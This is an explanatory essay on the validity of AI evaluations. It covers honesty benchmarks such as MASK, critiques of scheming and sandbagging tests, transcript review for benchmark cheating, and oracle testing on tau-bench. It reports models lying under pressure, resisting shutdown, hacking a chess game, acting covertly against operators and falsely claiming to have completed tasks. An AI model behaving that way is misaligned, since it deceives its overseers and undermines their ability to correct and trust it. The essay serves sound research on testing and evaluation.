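| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to malicious prompts | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint from harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

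If one component captures 70.8 per cent of the variation in the ability tests, a typical ability test correlates with it at roughly √0.708, or 84 per cent. TruthfulQA's correlation was similar, so it behaved much like the twelve ability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability or with the computing power used in training. The paper uses the term *safetywashing* for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

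The choice of formula can cause the same confusion. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. Many researchers measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always has the same confidence, it works out as:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is 60 per cent confident in every answer and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is always certain but right 95 per cent of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.05. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure based only on the first term.

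A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark has the wrong specification, because more capable models might be safer in that respect. A low correlation doesn't show that the specification is right either, as *Safetywashing* acknowledges, since random scores would also produce one. *Safetywashing* also accepts a test of weapons-related knowledge whose safety score has a correlation of −87.5 per cent with capability, because more capable models should be expected to know more dangerous things. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

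### How MASK separates belief from statement

*Safetywashing* recommended that designers report correlations with capability and look for safety properties that don't simply follow it. MASK, from many of the same researchers, did both for honesty. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The test has four steps:

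1. The model receives a "pressure prompt" written by a person, which gives it a reason to say something false. It might have to draft a press statement that would read better if the facts were different.
2. The evaluators ask about the same fact three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
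3. An LLM judge converts each response into a value for the proposition. Vague phrases such as "some people say" count as no answer.
4. A program compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which describes the benchmark's six types of prompt, notes an exception for prompts that give the model the facts in private instructions and encourage it to tell the user something else. With these prompts, there is no need to ask the model what it believes.

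Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose rates they list, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3 per cent with accuracy and −59.9 per cent with honesty. Larger models knew more but weren't more honest, which an accuracy test could never have revealed. (All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones have replaced them.)

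The negative figure for honesty is probably due in part to how the score is calculated. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. A model also can't lie on an example if it has no consistent belief. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on half of the examples and a large one on 90 per cent, and each lies on 40 per cent of those. The small model scores 80 per cent and the large one 64 per cent, although they lie equally often when they have a consistent belief. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often. They also calculate a version that leaves out the examples without a consistent belief, which is better for comparing models of different sizes.

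On 150 examples, MASK's automated results matched those based on human labels 86.4 per cent of the time. This is verification, because the labellers applied the same definition of lying as the automated scoring. The researchers also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6 per cent of clear cases. This is closer to an outside check, but it relies on the word of a model whose honesty is being tested.

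MASK's definition of lying is also open to dispute. In some examples the model lies to its user, but in others the user asks for disinformation to give to somebody else, and a model that complies could reasonably be called obedient to a bad request rather than dishonest. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small Llama models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points, which suggests that MASK partly measures how a model handles conflicting instructions.

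### Scheming and the lesson of the apes

The same question about instructions underlies the main critique of tests for *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares these tests with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers recorded such feats without working out how often they might happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

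Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for relying heavily on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in language that assumes human-like intentions. They add that not every study has all these faults.

The complaint about controls is the most useful one for designers. In one study of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told or trained models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, and the models did so. That result fits the idea that models follow instructions as well as it fits the idea that they might hide their abilities. In other tests, researchers tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then tell it to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless story, in which a model has instructions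 to recommend dessert A and then learns that dessert B is better. If the model wavers as often over desserts, its wavering over shutdown is weak evidence that it wants to survive.

A missing control can hide a specification error. The target is a tendency to pursue harmful goals, while the specification is a harmful act in one particular scenario, which a model might commit by scheming or by obeying. A study of chess-playing models had a similar weakness, because its definition of hacking the game included unexpected moves that might have been meant to confuse the opponent. Bad players make unexpected moves too. (Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games.)

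Apollo Research, which ran some of the best-known scheming tests, had answered part of this critique before it appeared. *OpenAI's o1 tried to avoid being shut down and lied about it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Apollo's reply to the objection that models were only acting out stories about evil AI: such models "could still cause real harm when they are deployed". Apollo also presented its self-preservation tests as tests of what a model *can* do, not how often it would do it.

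Summerfield and colleagues expected this sort of reply. They agree that the ability to scheme creates a risk, but think the risk is much smaller if the model follows instructions. They also concede that adding every possible control could delay urgent findings, since models change every few months.

Each side is right about a different target. An evaluator who wants to know what damage a model might do after a careless instruction should count sabotage even if the model is playing a role, but one who wants to know whether the model has harmful goals of its own needs the control condition. OpenAI's later *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), written with Apollo, reports "behaviors consistent with scheming in controlled tests", which is a more modest claim than saying that models scheme, and easier to defend.

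### A detector that was right about the wrong thing

*Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a LessWrong post that has not been peer reviewed, describes how a team separated two explanations for a model's resistance. In a standard scenario, a security agent learns that its operators are about to turn it into an attack tool. If it resists, it may be protecting its own goal or trying to prevent harm. The team wrote four versions to cover every combination of the two motives. In one, the model keeps its own goal but learns that the operators are about to deploy a harmful successor alongside it.

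The team used a detector for covert actions, which counted Claude Opus 4.6 as responding in 12 per cent of 60 runs of this version. A second classifier then sorted the transcripts into secret sabotage, open objection and no response. Opus had objected openly in the other 88 per cent of runs, for example by recommending against deployment in its report, so it had responded in every run. The team had also nearly dropped another model, Minimax-M3, as unresponsive, although it responded in 79 per cent of runs.

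The detector had applied its definition correctly, since Opus did act covertly in 12 per cent of runs. The mistake was to read that figure as the share of runs in which the model responded to the harm in any way.

The same project also had an implementation error. The scoring program read an empty file at the start of each run and recorded a violation before the model had done anything. This made OpenAI's o1 seem much more likely to misbehave when it thought nobody was watching. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives, and o1's result fell to zero after the fix.

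The team had only 35 transcripts, all hand-labelled by one person, for the final check of its new classifier. Even so, the result for Opus doesn't depend on fine distinctions, because a written recommendation against deployment is easy to recognise.

### How sound results can add up to a false assessment

Bowkis and colleagues, who also work at the AI Security Institute, extend the problem from single tests to the overall judgement that a model is safe. They imagine a developer whose AI agents carry out alignment research on the next generation of agents. From this research, the developer has to estimate the probability that the new model is scheming. The argument goes as follows:

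1. Nobody can safely observe the target, so each study measures a proxy.
2. Somebody has to judge what the proxy reveals about the target. No clear criteria exist for this, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.
3. Some of these judgements will therefore be wrong without anyone noticing. Training AI agents to win human approval makes matters worse, because the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss.
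4. Even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, the studies share assumptions and methods, and perhaps the same AI author. Their uncertainties are therefore correlated.
5. A developer who treats them as independent will be too confident.
6. In most fields, later work would correct the mistake. Here, the developer may release a dangerous model first.

Their example is a set of ten papers that all find no scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance beforehand that the model is scheming, and that a model that isn't scheming would pass all ten tests. If the theory is right, a scheming model has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others. There is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes them all.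 A scheming model would then have a 55 per cent chance of passing any single test.

The model passes all ten tests. A developer who treats the passes as independent will put the chance of scheming at 0.06 per cent, but the correct figure is 2.5 per cent, about 40 times higher. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would reduce it only to 2.4 per cent, because the shared theory acts like a blind spot shared by several layers of checking. The developer's estimate can be this far off even if none of the papers contains a mistake.

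This part of the argument is sound, and it also applies to human researchers. A developer who knows about the shared theory can allow for it, as in this calculation. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks as a way to map such links, but they are more worried about links that nobody has noticed.

Other parts of the paper rest on assumptions. It is an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't measure whether AI-written studies have more correlated errors than human ones. It reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of samples. This shows that AI agents make serious errors, but people caught these, so it is weak evidence about errors that escape review. The paper also cites the aether, a medium for light waves that most 19th-century physicists believed in, as evidence of flawed human judgement. Physicists eventually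 abandoned the idea, so the example also supports the view that science corrects itself.

A lot therefore depends on whether developers could correct a mistake in time. If they could release a model gradually, watch it closely and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, they would get some of the feedback that, according to the argument, they lack. This would work less well with a model that was good at scheming, which could behave well until supervision relaxed. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models' intentions are frequently explicit in their written reasoning. Their conclusion concerns more capable models and remains a reasoned forecast.

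### When one description produces the whole evaluation

Developers have also begun to automate the design of evaluations. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's Petri, an open-source auditing tool, as an example of AI agents that generate test environments. Another Anthropic tool, Bloom, builds a whole evaluation from one written description of a behaviour. Any such tool has to interpret the description, invent scenarios, run the model through them and grade the results.

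Suppose someone asks a tool that writes evaluations to measure dishonesty, and describes it as "telling users things that are false". The tool might well write questions that models often get wrong, since these produce many false statements for the grader to count. A poorly informed model would then look dishonest, while a well-informed model that lied only under pressure would look honest. More scenarios or a human grader wouldn't help, because both would rely on the same description.

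Automation removes some chances to notice the problem. Someone writing an evaluation by hand may realise halfway through that the questions test knowledge. Ren and colleagues tried generating MASK's pressure prompts automatically, but the results lacked quality and variety, so they had people write the prompts instead. They used automation for the propositions, neutral questions and reference answers. Models have improved since then, so automatically generated pressure prompts might be better today.

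These tools do have an advantage: the specification is written down and takes only a minute to read, so anyone who spots the fault can change the sentence and rerun everything. If nobody does, the fault can spread well beyond one evaluation. Bowkis and colleagues warn that once AI agents design the measures that other agents try to improve, a flaw in a measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

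### What developers do when a test leaves something out

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), researchers at Stanford and Harvard, model evaluation as a game. An evaluator publishes how it will choose and score tasks, and a developer then builds whichever model it expects to score best. Society cares about more tasks than the evaluator knows about. The researchers prove that in this game no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best model for society.

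In a simplified version, suppose a developer can divide its effort between refusing dangerous requests, *x*, and honesty, *y*, subject to the limit x² + y² ≤ 1. Society values the two equally, so the value of a model is (x + y)/2. This value is highest, at 0.71, when x and y are both 0.71. If the evaluator tests only refusals, the developer will choose x = 1 and y = 0. The published score then rises from 0.71 to 1.00, while the value to society falls to 0.50.

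The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that every omission does harm. If honesty improved whenever developers improved the things they measured, leaving it out would do little harm. TruthfulQA's high correlation with capability suggests that factual accuracy does improve this way, but MASK's results suggest that honesty doesn't.

Truong and colleagues propose choosing tasks at random and keeping the choice secret. A developer who can't tell what the evaluator will test has a reason to cover everything it might test. If the developer in the example thinks the evaluator is equally likely to test refusals and honesty, it will choose the best model for society, even if the evaluator has no honesty test. The method works here because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. If the developer puts the chance of an honesty test at only 10 per cent, the value to society drops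 to 0.55.

Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because each round of testing reveals some of the tasks. Using fewer tasks per round reveals them more slowly but makes the scores noisier. The lasting remedy in the model is for the evaluator to keep identifying what its tests omit and adding it. In simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability rather than safety, the harm from leaked tasks rose at first and then fell with these corrections, but kept growing without them. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks already work.

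They list incident reports from users as one way an evaluator can discover a gap. The man with chest pain, or his family, would have good reason to complain about the insurer's chatbot, but a user who has believed a model's lie doesn't know there is anything to report.

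## Which technical tests can examine the oracle itself, and where do they stop?

Evaluators can test an oracle directly, without waiting for complaints, by using methods from software testing. Some take only minutes to run. Each method compares the oracle with something else, such as a case with a known answer, a second program or an expert's judgement. The comparison can expose an error only if whatever the oracle is compared with doesn't contain the same error.

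### Known answers, state checks and planted faults

A *known-answer control* is a case whose correct verdict the evaluator knows in advance. The simplest one for an AI agent is a run in which the agent does nothing. If the scoring program passes that run, something is wrong with the program.

Chen wrote three controls of this kind for τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, and added five state checks. The state checks test whether scoring a run disturbs the database the agent has been working on, and they don't require anyone to know the right verdict. Disturbance is a risk in τ-bench because the scoring program works out the correct final state by running the reference solution on that same database.

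| Type | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Known answer | A run that achieves nothing fails, and so does one that includes the required words without making the required changes |
| Known answer | The reference solution passes |
| Known answer | An accepted alternative spelling of a required output passes |
| State | Scoring a run leaves the database unchanged |
| State | Scoring the same run twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same database |
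| State | The order of scoring makes no difference to the verdicts |
| State | If the scoring program hits an error midway, it restores the database and reports the error |
| State | After the session ends, the database is still as the agent left it, with no extra actions on record |

To find out whether the eight checks worked, Chen deliberately broke the scoring program, a method called *fault injection*. There were seven classes of defect:

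- never restoring the database after scoring
- restoring it only when scoring succeeds
- restoring the database but not the record of the agent's actions
- letting one verdict depend on earlier ones
- passing every run
- ignoring the database
- rejecting any output that doesn't match the expected text exactly

Chen wrote 21 faulty versions across these classes and tried each on τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial domain, which made 63 combinations. In six of them, the faulty version was indistinguishable from a correct one in trial runs. The checks caught 54 of the other 57, including some in every class, and raised no false alarms on a correct program.

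All three misses involved the same faulty version, once in each domain. That version suppressed its own errors, so the error-handling check had nothing to examine and recorded "not applicable". Evaluators who use such checks should treat "not applicable" as a result that needs explaining.

Both types of check were necessary. A scoring program that passes everything can leave the database clean, so the state checks will miss it. The do-nothing control made 15 detections that no other check made, the most of any check. But Chen wrote the faults as well as the checks, so 54 out of 57 isn't an estimate of what share of unknown faults the checks would find.

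### The fault in the τ-bench scores

The work began with a real fault in τ-bench, whose scoring program ran the reference solution and then left the result in the database. τ-bench's own scores were unaffected, because the program returned the correct verdict and the benchmark's runner used it without reading the database again.

Chen's harness, however, scored each run separately after the session ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so the harness was comparing it with itself. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye would pass the database test. Chen traces the side effect to the benchmark and the second scoring to the harness. Either program could look correct to someone who reviewed it without the other.

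Chen had recorded 4,320 conversations this way and couldn't regenerate them, because the company serving the models doesn't keep fixed versions. But the recordings included every action the agents had taken, so Chen could replay them on a clean database. All 33,402 responses from the agents' tools matched the originals character for character, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful. Database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent.

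| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The agent in first place dropped to third. However, neither set of scores established a winner, because the gap between the top two was 0.28 percentage points before the correction and 1.20 after it, and both gaps could easily be chance. The correction did show that two of the Qwen agents were ahead of DeepSeek's by more than seven points, which the faulty scores had hidden. (The comparison covers only 30 retail tasks.)

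Two of the state checks would have caught this fault before anyone recorded a conversation. Scoring one finished run twice would have been enough, because the first scoring changes the input to the second. Neither check needs a person or a model call.

The method didn't transfer to a second benchmark because the controls need a correct final state for comparison, and that benchmark constructs one only inside its own runs, where outside programs can't access it. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for that benchmark. Benchmark designers who want outsiders to test their oracles will have to make the correct final state available.

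Even when the checks work, what they can detect depends on where the known answers come from. The repaired τ-bench program passes all eight checks, but it would still give a passing grade to an agent that insulted the customer throughout, because none of the controls includes a rude agent. SWE-bench has the same weakness because the original repair always passes its own tests, so a control based on that reference solution reveals no problems.

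The insurer's engineer could plant faults too. Ballı did this on a small scale with the sentences that a program left unchanged by design. If the engineer wrote 20 bad answers to test the two-question form, the answers would probably give wrong dosages or omit the referral, and the form would catch them all. An emergency doctor asked to write 20 dangerous answers would probably include one that fails to mention an ambulance, and the form would pass it.

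### Relations between two runs

Even when nobody knows the right answer to a single case, people may know how the answers to two cases should be related. Checking that relation is called *metamorphic testing*. Suppose a program calculates sines to 100 significant figures. A tester may have no independent value for the sine of 1.234 at that precision, but sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the tester can run the program on both 1.234 and π − 1.234. If the outputs differ by more than a rounding error, the program has a fault.

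If the outputs match, the tester has learned less. A program that doubles every sine will pass, and so will one that always returns zero. A second relation, sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, catches both, because the doubled sines give 4 and the zeros give 0. Testers therefore use several relations, but a wrong program can still satisfy all of them.

Two of Chen's state checks are metamorphic relations. Verdicts should stay the same when a run is scored twice and when the runs are scored in a different order. A common metamorphic test for an LLM judge is to show it two answers, then swap their order and check that it still prefers the same one. This catches a judge that prefers whichever answer comes first, but it misses one that always prefers the longer answer, because swapping the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

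The relation also has to be true, which isn't always obvious for language models. One plausible relation is that an agent should do equally well when the simulated customer writes in Chinese instead of English. Chen tested this by counting how often one agent stalled. In the retail tasks it stalled in 6.5 per cent of English conversations and 13.2 per cent of Chinese ones, but in the airline tasks it stalled in 9.7 per cent of English conversations and 4.3 per cent of Chinese ones. Chen doesn't treat either difference as a fault in the oracle, because an agent may legitimately behave differently when its input changes.

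A well-chosen relation could have exposed the insurer's specification error. A tester could keep the chatbot's mild reply about seeing a doctor and change the question from a dull ache after gardening to crushing pain that spreads down the left arm. The verdict should change, because the reply is reasonable in the first case and dangerous in the second, but under the form it passes both times. This test is much easier to write than a better form because it doesn't require a full definition of safe advice. But its author must already suspect that urgency matters. Someone who worked only from the form would write relations such as "adding a false statement should turn a pass into a fail", and the form would satisfy them.

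### Several reference programs

Another approach is to get the expected answer from more than one source. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of doing this in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*. They used programming competition problems for which the competition sites had accepted some programs and rejected others. A language model wrote test inputs, and one accepted program supplied the expected outputs. They scored each set of tests by how many of the rejected programs it caught.

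The team tested whether making small automatic changes to the inputs would produce better tests. With one accepted program as the reference, the share of faulty programs caught appeared to rise by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points across two models and two groups of problems. The team then ran the same tests through the other accepted programs and dropped any test on which one of them crashed or disagreed. After this filtering, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.2, so using a single reference had inflated the improvement by 9.5 to 14.9 points.

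Most of the dropped inputs seem to have broken the rules of the problem. For instance, if a problem specifies a list with at least one number, a test with an empty list can't show whether a program is correct. The reference program still returns something, and if a rejected program returns something else, the test appears to have caught an error. A single reference program can't reveal this, because there is no other reference output to compare with its own.

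Disagreement among accepted programs is good evidence of a bad test, but not proof. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the inputs on which the accepted programs had disagreed or failed, without knowing how any program had behaved. From their joint judgements, Liang and colleagues estimate that 94.4 per cent of such inputs were invalid and 3.6 per cent were valid. When the input is valid, one of the accepted programs probably has a fault that the competition site did not detect.

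Agreement among the programs is weaker evidence still because, as Liang and colleagues point out, accepted programs may share a fault. Programs written by language models have this problem too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a preprint in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's missile experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but many programs still failed together, particularly where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

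Agreement among references is stronger evidence when the references were produced independently. Mughal and Bilal rank agreement among independently developed programs highest, then agreement among existing programs, and agreement among several programs by the same language model lowest. The same applies to people who write reference answers for an evaluation, since three engineers who all worked from the two-question form would provide little more evidence than one.

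### Reading the transcripts

Besides checking verdicts, an evaluator can read the *transcripts*, the full records of what a model wrote and did, to see whether the runs that passed should have.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with its own past evaluations. It looked for cases in which a model had succeeded through a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the evaluators had implemented it. In an internal version of one cybersecurity benchmark, at least 4.8 per cent of the transcripts contained such a success. The scoring program checked only for a certain outcome, but the evaluators cared how the model reached it. On two other benchmarks, the lower bounds for individual types of unintended success were between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent.

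According to NIST's *Background*, validity depends on whether the success matches the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. This definition is sensible, but it requires a reviewer to know what the evaluator intended. In the cybersecurity case, the evaluators' instructions had left out part of that intent, and CAISI later added the missing condition to the written rules. The fault therefore lay partly in the specification, and reading transcripts helped to reveal it.

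Reading a small sample often isn't enough. If 0.3 per cent of the transcripts contain a problem, someone who reads 100 of them has only a 26 per cent chance of seeing one, and needs to read about 1,000 for a 95 per cent chance. CAISI therefore uses language models as reviewers. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that each model gets the full transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known problems with examples, plus a category for anything else. Each model then reports what it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10. The tool averages the results of several reviewers, and CAISI's published figures count detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

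CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adds that the reviewers spotted unintended solutions much more reliably once they knew the intended one. One approach was to have them flag every success that differed from it. This makes the reviewers depend on the designer's idea of a good solution. If the insurer's engineer gave "tells the user to consult a doctor" as the intended solution, the chest-pain reply would match it and no reviewer would have a reason to flag it.

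*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of automated reading. It used *scanners*, language models each instructed to look for one type of flaw. The four types were answers the tested model could access, broken tools, unclear instructions about answer format, and tasks a model could pass by guessing. The scanners found confirmed flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a person reading transcripts at random would probably have missed. They also missed cases, and their accuracy varied considerably between benchmarks. The people who labelled the final test set could see the scanners' output, which may have made their labels agree with it more often.

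Mohl and colleagues also calculated how much reading it takes to rule out a common flaw. Let *p* be the share of transcripts that show the flaw, and *s* the chance that a reviewer notices it in a transcript that shows it. Then:

chance of finding nothing in *n* transcripts = (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

If a flaw appears in 5 per cent of transcripts and a person notices it 80 per cent of the time, someone who reads 75 transcripts has just under a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing. A scanner that notices it 50 per cent of the time has about the same chance after reading 120. Finding no flaw in that many transcripts is reasonable evidence that it affects fewer than 5 per cent of all transcripts.

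If nobody is looking for a flaw, *s* in the formula is close to zero, so the chance of finding nothing stays close to 100 per cent however many transcripts the reviewers read. A scanner for broken tools, for example, won't report that the insurer's form ignores urgency, even after checking a million conversations.

Reading transcripts can reveal scores that are too high or too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks from METR, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16 per cent. Mohl and colleagues mention a review of 6,390 transcripts at the UK AI Security Institute, which found that one model had declined about 30 per cent of its tasks. A table of scores would have shown these refusals only as failures.

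Examining transcripts can also expose faults outside the scoring program. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one of the agents supplied with τ-bench had examples from the benchmark in its instructions, which the team discovered only after evaluating the agent. But transcripts are poorly suited to finding the fault that Chen found, because they show what the agent did, not what the scoring program later did to the database. Mohl and colleagues left out checks that compare database states for much the same reason. An evaluator who has the resources for both methods should use both.

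### Comparison with an outside measure

A statistician could fairly object to the claim that sound statistics leave a wrong specification in place. Psychologists have used statistics to test the validity of their measures for decades, and they have three standard ways to do it:

- *Convergent validity*: the measure should agree with other measures of the same property, preferably ones that work differently.
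- *Discriminant validity*: it should not closely follow properties that it isn't meant to measure.
- *Criterion validity*: it should agree with, or predict, an outcome that people accept as a standard, such as later performance in a job.

AI evaluators can use all three. Chen, for example, counted a conversation as stalled if the agent gave at least five replies in a row of no more than two tokens each, without using a tool. To check whether this rule matched what a reader would call stalling, Chen had a language model from a different family judge whether the agent had stopped making progress in 212 conversations. The model returned 210 usable verdicts and agreed with the rule on 98.1 per cent of them. This is a small test of convergent validity, and Chen notes that no person judged the conversations.

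TruthfulQA did badly as a measure of honesty on a discriminant test, which correlated its scores with general ability. METR ran a criterion test when it compared SWE-bench results with maintainers' decisions. These studies found real specification errors with ordinary statistics, so the objection is correct. Statistics can test a specification, as long as somebody supplies a measure from outside it.

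The result then depends on the choice of that measure. The Society of Actuaries tested the health-risk algorithm against cost. Obermeyer's team tested it against both cost and health, and only the comparison with health could reveal the bias. The difference in their choices came from a judgement about what the software was for, not from the statistics.

The insurer could make the same mistake. Of its 1,000 answers, 970 passed the form. Suppose the insurer asks pharmacists whether each answer is medically accurate, and they fail 30 answers, 25 of which also failed the form. Their verdicts have a correlation of 0.83 with the form's, which would look excellent in a report. Suppose the insurer instead asks emergency doctors whether each answer is safe. They fail the 30 answers that failed the form and also the 300 mild replies to emergencies, and the correlation falls to 0.25. Both calculations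 are right, but the insurer would probably think of the pharmacists first, because the form checks for false statements and pharmacists are good at finding them.

A discriminant test needs a similar judgement, because someone has to decide which correlations would count against a benchmark. A strong correlation with general ability counted against TruthfulQA but not against the test of dangerous knowledge, and no one could have justified that difference from the numbers alone.

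A disagreement between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong. METR had to adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency before it could use their decisions as a standard, and for a property such as scheming there isn't even an imperfect standard.

### Where does the verdict get its authority?

Since every method compares the oracle with something else, it helps to ask what that other thing rests on. Mughal and Bilal sorted their 83 studies by the source of the oracle's authority. The studies concern tests of ordinary software, but each category has a counterpart in AI evaluation:

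| Source of authority | Studies | A counterpart in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of intended behaviour | 35 | A written policy on safe advice |
| The current code or its existing tests | 17 | The project tests that SWE-bench uses |
| The language model's own knowledge | 17 | A judge model that gets no marking criteria |
| Criteria that a person supplies for the occasion | 7 | A form written for one evaluation |
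| A separate program | 5 | A second reference solution |
| An earlier version | 2 | Answers from last year's chatbot |
| Obvious faults such as crashes | 0 | An empty reply |

A check is most useful when it relies on a different source than the oracle does. If a judge model relies on its own knowledge and the evaluator checks it with another model that does the same, neither model's judgment is compared with anything external. Comparing a project's tests with the repair they came from has the same problem, because the tests are not independent of the repair.

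The reviewed studies often checked their oracles in a way that has this weakness. In 52 of the 83, the researchers compared the new oracle with an existing one that they took to be correct. Only 13 planted faults to see whether the oracle would catch them, and three didn't assess the oracle at all. An oracle that reproduces the mistakes of an older one will score well on resemblance. This matters because 38 studies reported oracles that were too weak to catch the faults they should, compared with 11 that reported oracles too strict to accept correct behaviour. (Mughal and Bilal caution that how often researchers report a problem may not match how often it occurs.)

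The largest group relies on a description of what the software should do, which is usually the best authority available but can still be wrong. Mughal and Bilal present their ranking of sources as a conceptual claim rather than a measured result, and accept that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested reference program.

Ghanem argues that an oracle, whether it is a language model, a fixed program or a formal proof, compares something with a stated requirement but cannot decide if that requirement is the right one. Ghanem gives the right to decide to whoever the system is for, without assuming that they will decide well.

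Outside measures are a partial exception, since an emergency doctor's verdict doesn't come from the insurer's form and can contradict it. But the comparison shows only that the form and the doctors disagree about 300 answers. Someone has to think of asking the doctors in the first place, and then decide whether they are right.

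## Does review of the design by domain experts catch the error?

Evaluators can make sure that somebody asks the doctors by holding a *design review*, in which people who know the subject check the plan before any model is run. Faults are easier to fix at this stage because the evaluation is still a document and nobody has a score to defend. The insurer's pharmacists arrived after the engineer had settled the rule and saw only the lists of facts, so they reviewed the answer key, not the design.

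### Four questions about the chatbot plan

A review should start with the definition of the target. Salaudeen and colleagues start with the claim the evaluator hopes to make and ask whether it is about something directly measurable, whether the test measures that thing, and whether the argument from the test to the claim depends on an abstract property. Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They consider it a fairly small inference that the model can answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but a very large one that it reasons like a human expert, since human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability.

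The insurer wants to claim that its chatbot gives the public safe medical advice. Safety is abstract, so the reviewer first asks what it consists of. An emergency doctor would probably mention urgency within a minute. The engineer could then add urgency to the form or narrow the claim.

Next, the reviewer looks for what the tasks leave out. The engineer wrote 1,000 single questions, but members of the public also write about their babies, mention the worrying symptom only in passing, and reply to the first answer. Single questions can't test whether the chatbot asks for a missing detail before it reassures someone.

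The third question is what the scoring rewards. A reviewer can test this on paper by looking for a bad answer that passes and a good answer that fails. A program that replied "Please consult a doctor" to every message would score 100 per cent on the insurer's form, because the reply contains no false statement and always gives the referral. A reviewer without medical training could notice this, but a doctor is more useful for less familiar emergencies, such as a sudden, severe headache. Salaudeen and colleagues also ask what happens once people act on a score. In this case, developers would have a reason to add a referral to every answer, including the answer about the paper cut.

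Finally, the engineer and the reviewer agree on a result that would show that the measure is wrong. They might decide that emergency doctors will read ten randomly chosen answers that passed, and the engineer will revise the form if any of the ten is dangerous. In the invented evaluation, 300 of the 970 passing answers were mild replies to emergencies, so the ten would include at least one such reply 97.5 per cent of the time. Agreeing on the test in advance makes it harder for the engineer to explain away the doctors' objections.

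### What published benchmarks leave undefined

The first of these questions would be hard to answer for many published benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 reviewers then answered the same questions about each one.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
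|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what its designers say it does | 46.6% |
| Random sampling used for at least some of the tasks | 17.1% |
| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models | 84.0% |

Of the definitions the designers gave, 47.8 per cent were contested, as with "harmlessness". Some benchmarks (12.3 per cent) used only data that was easy to get.

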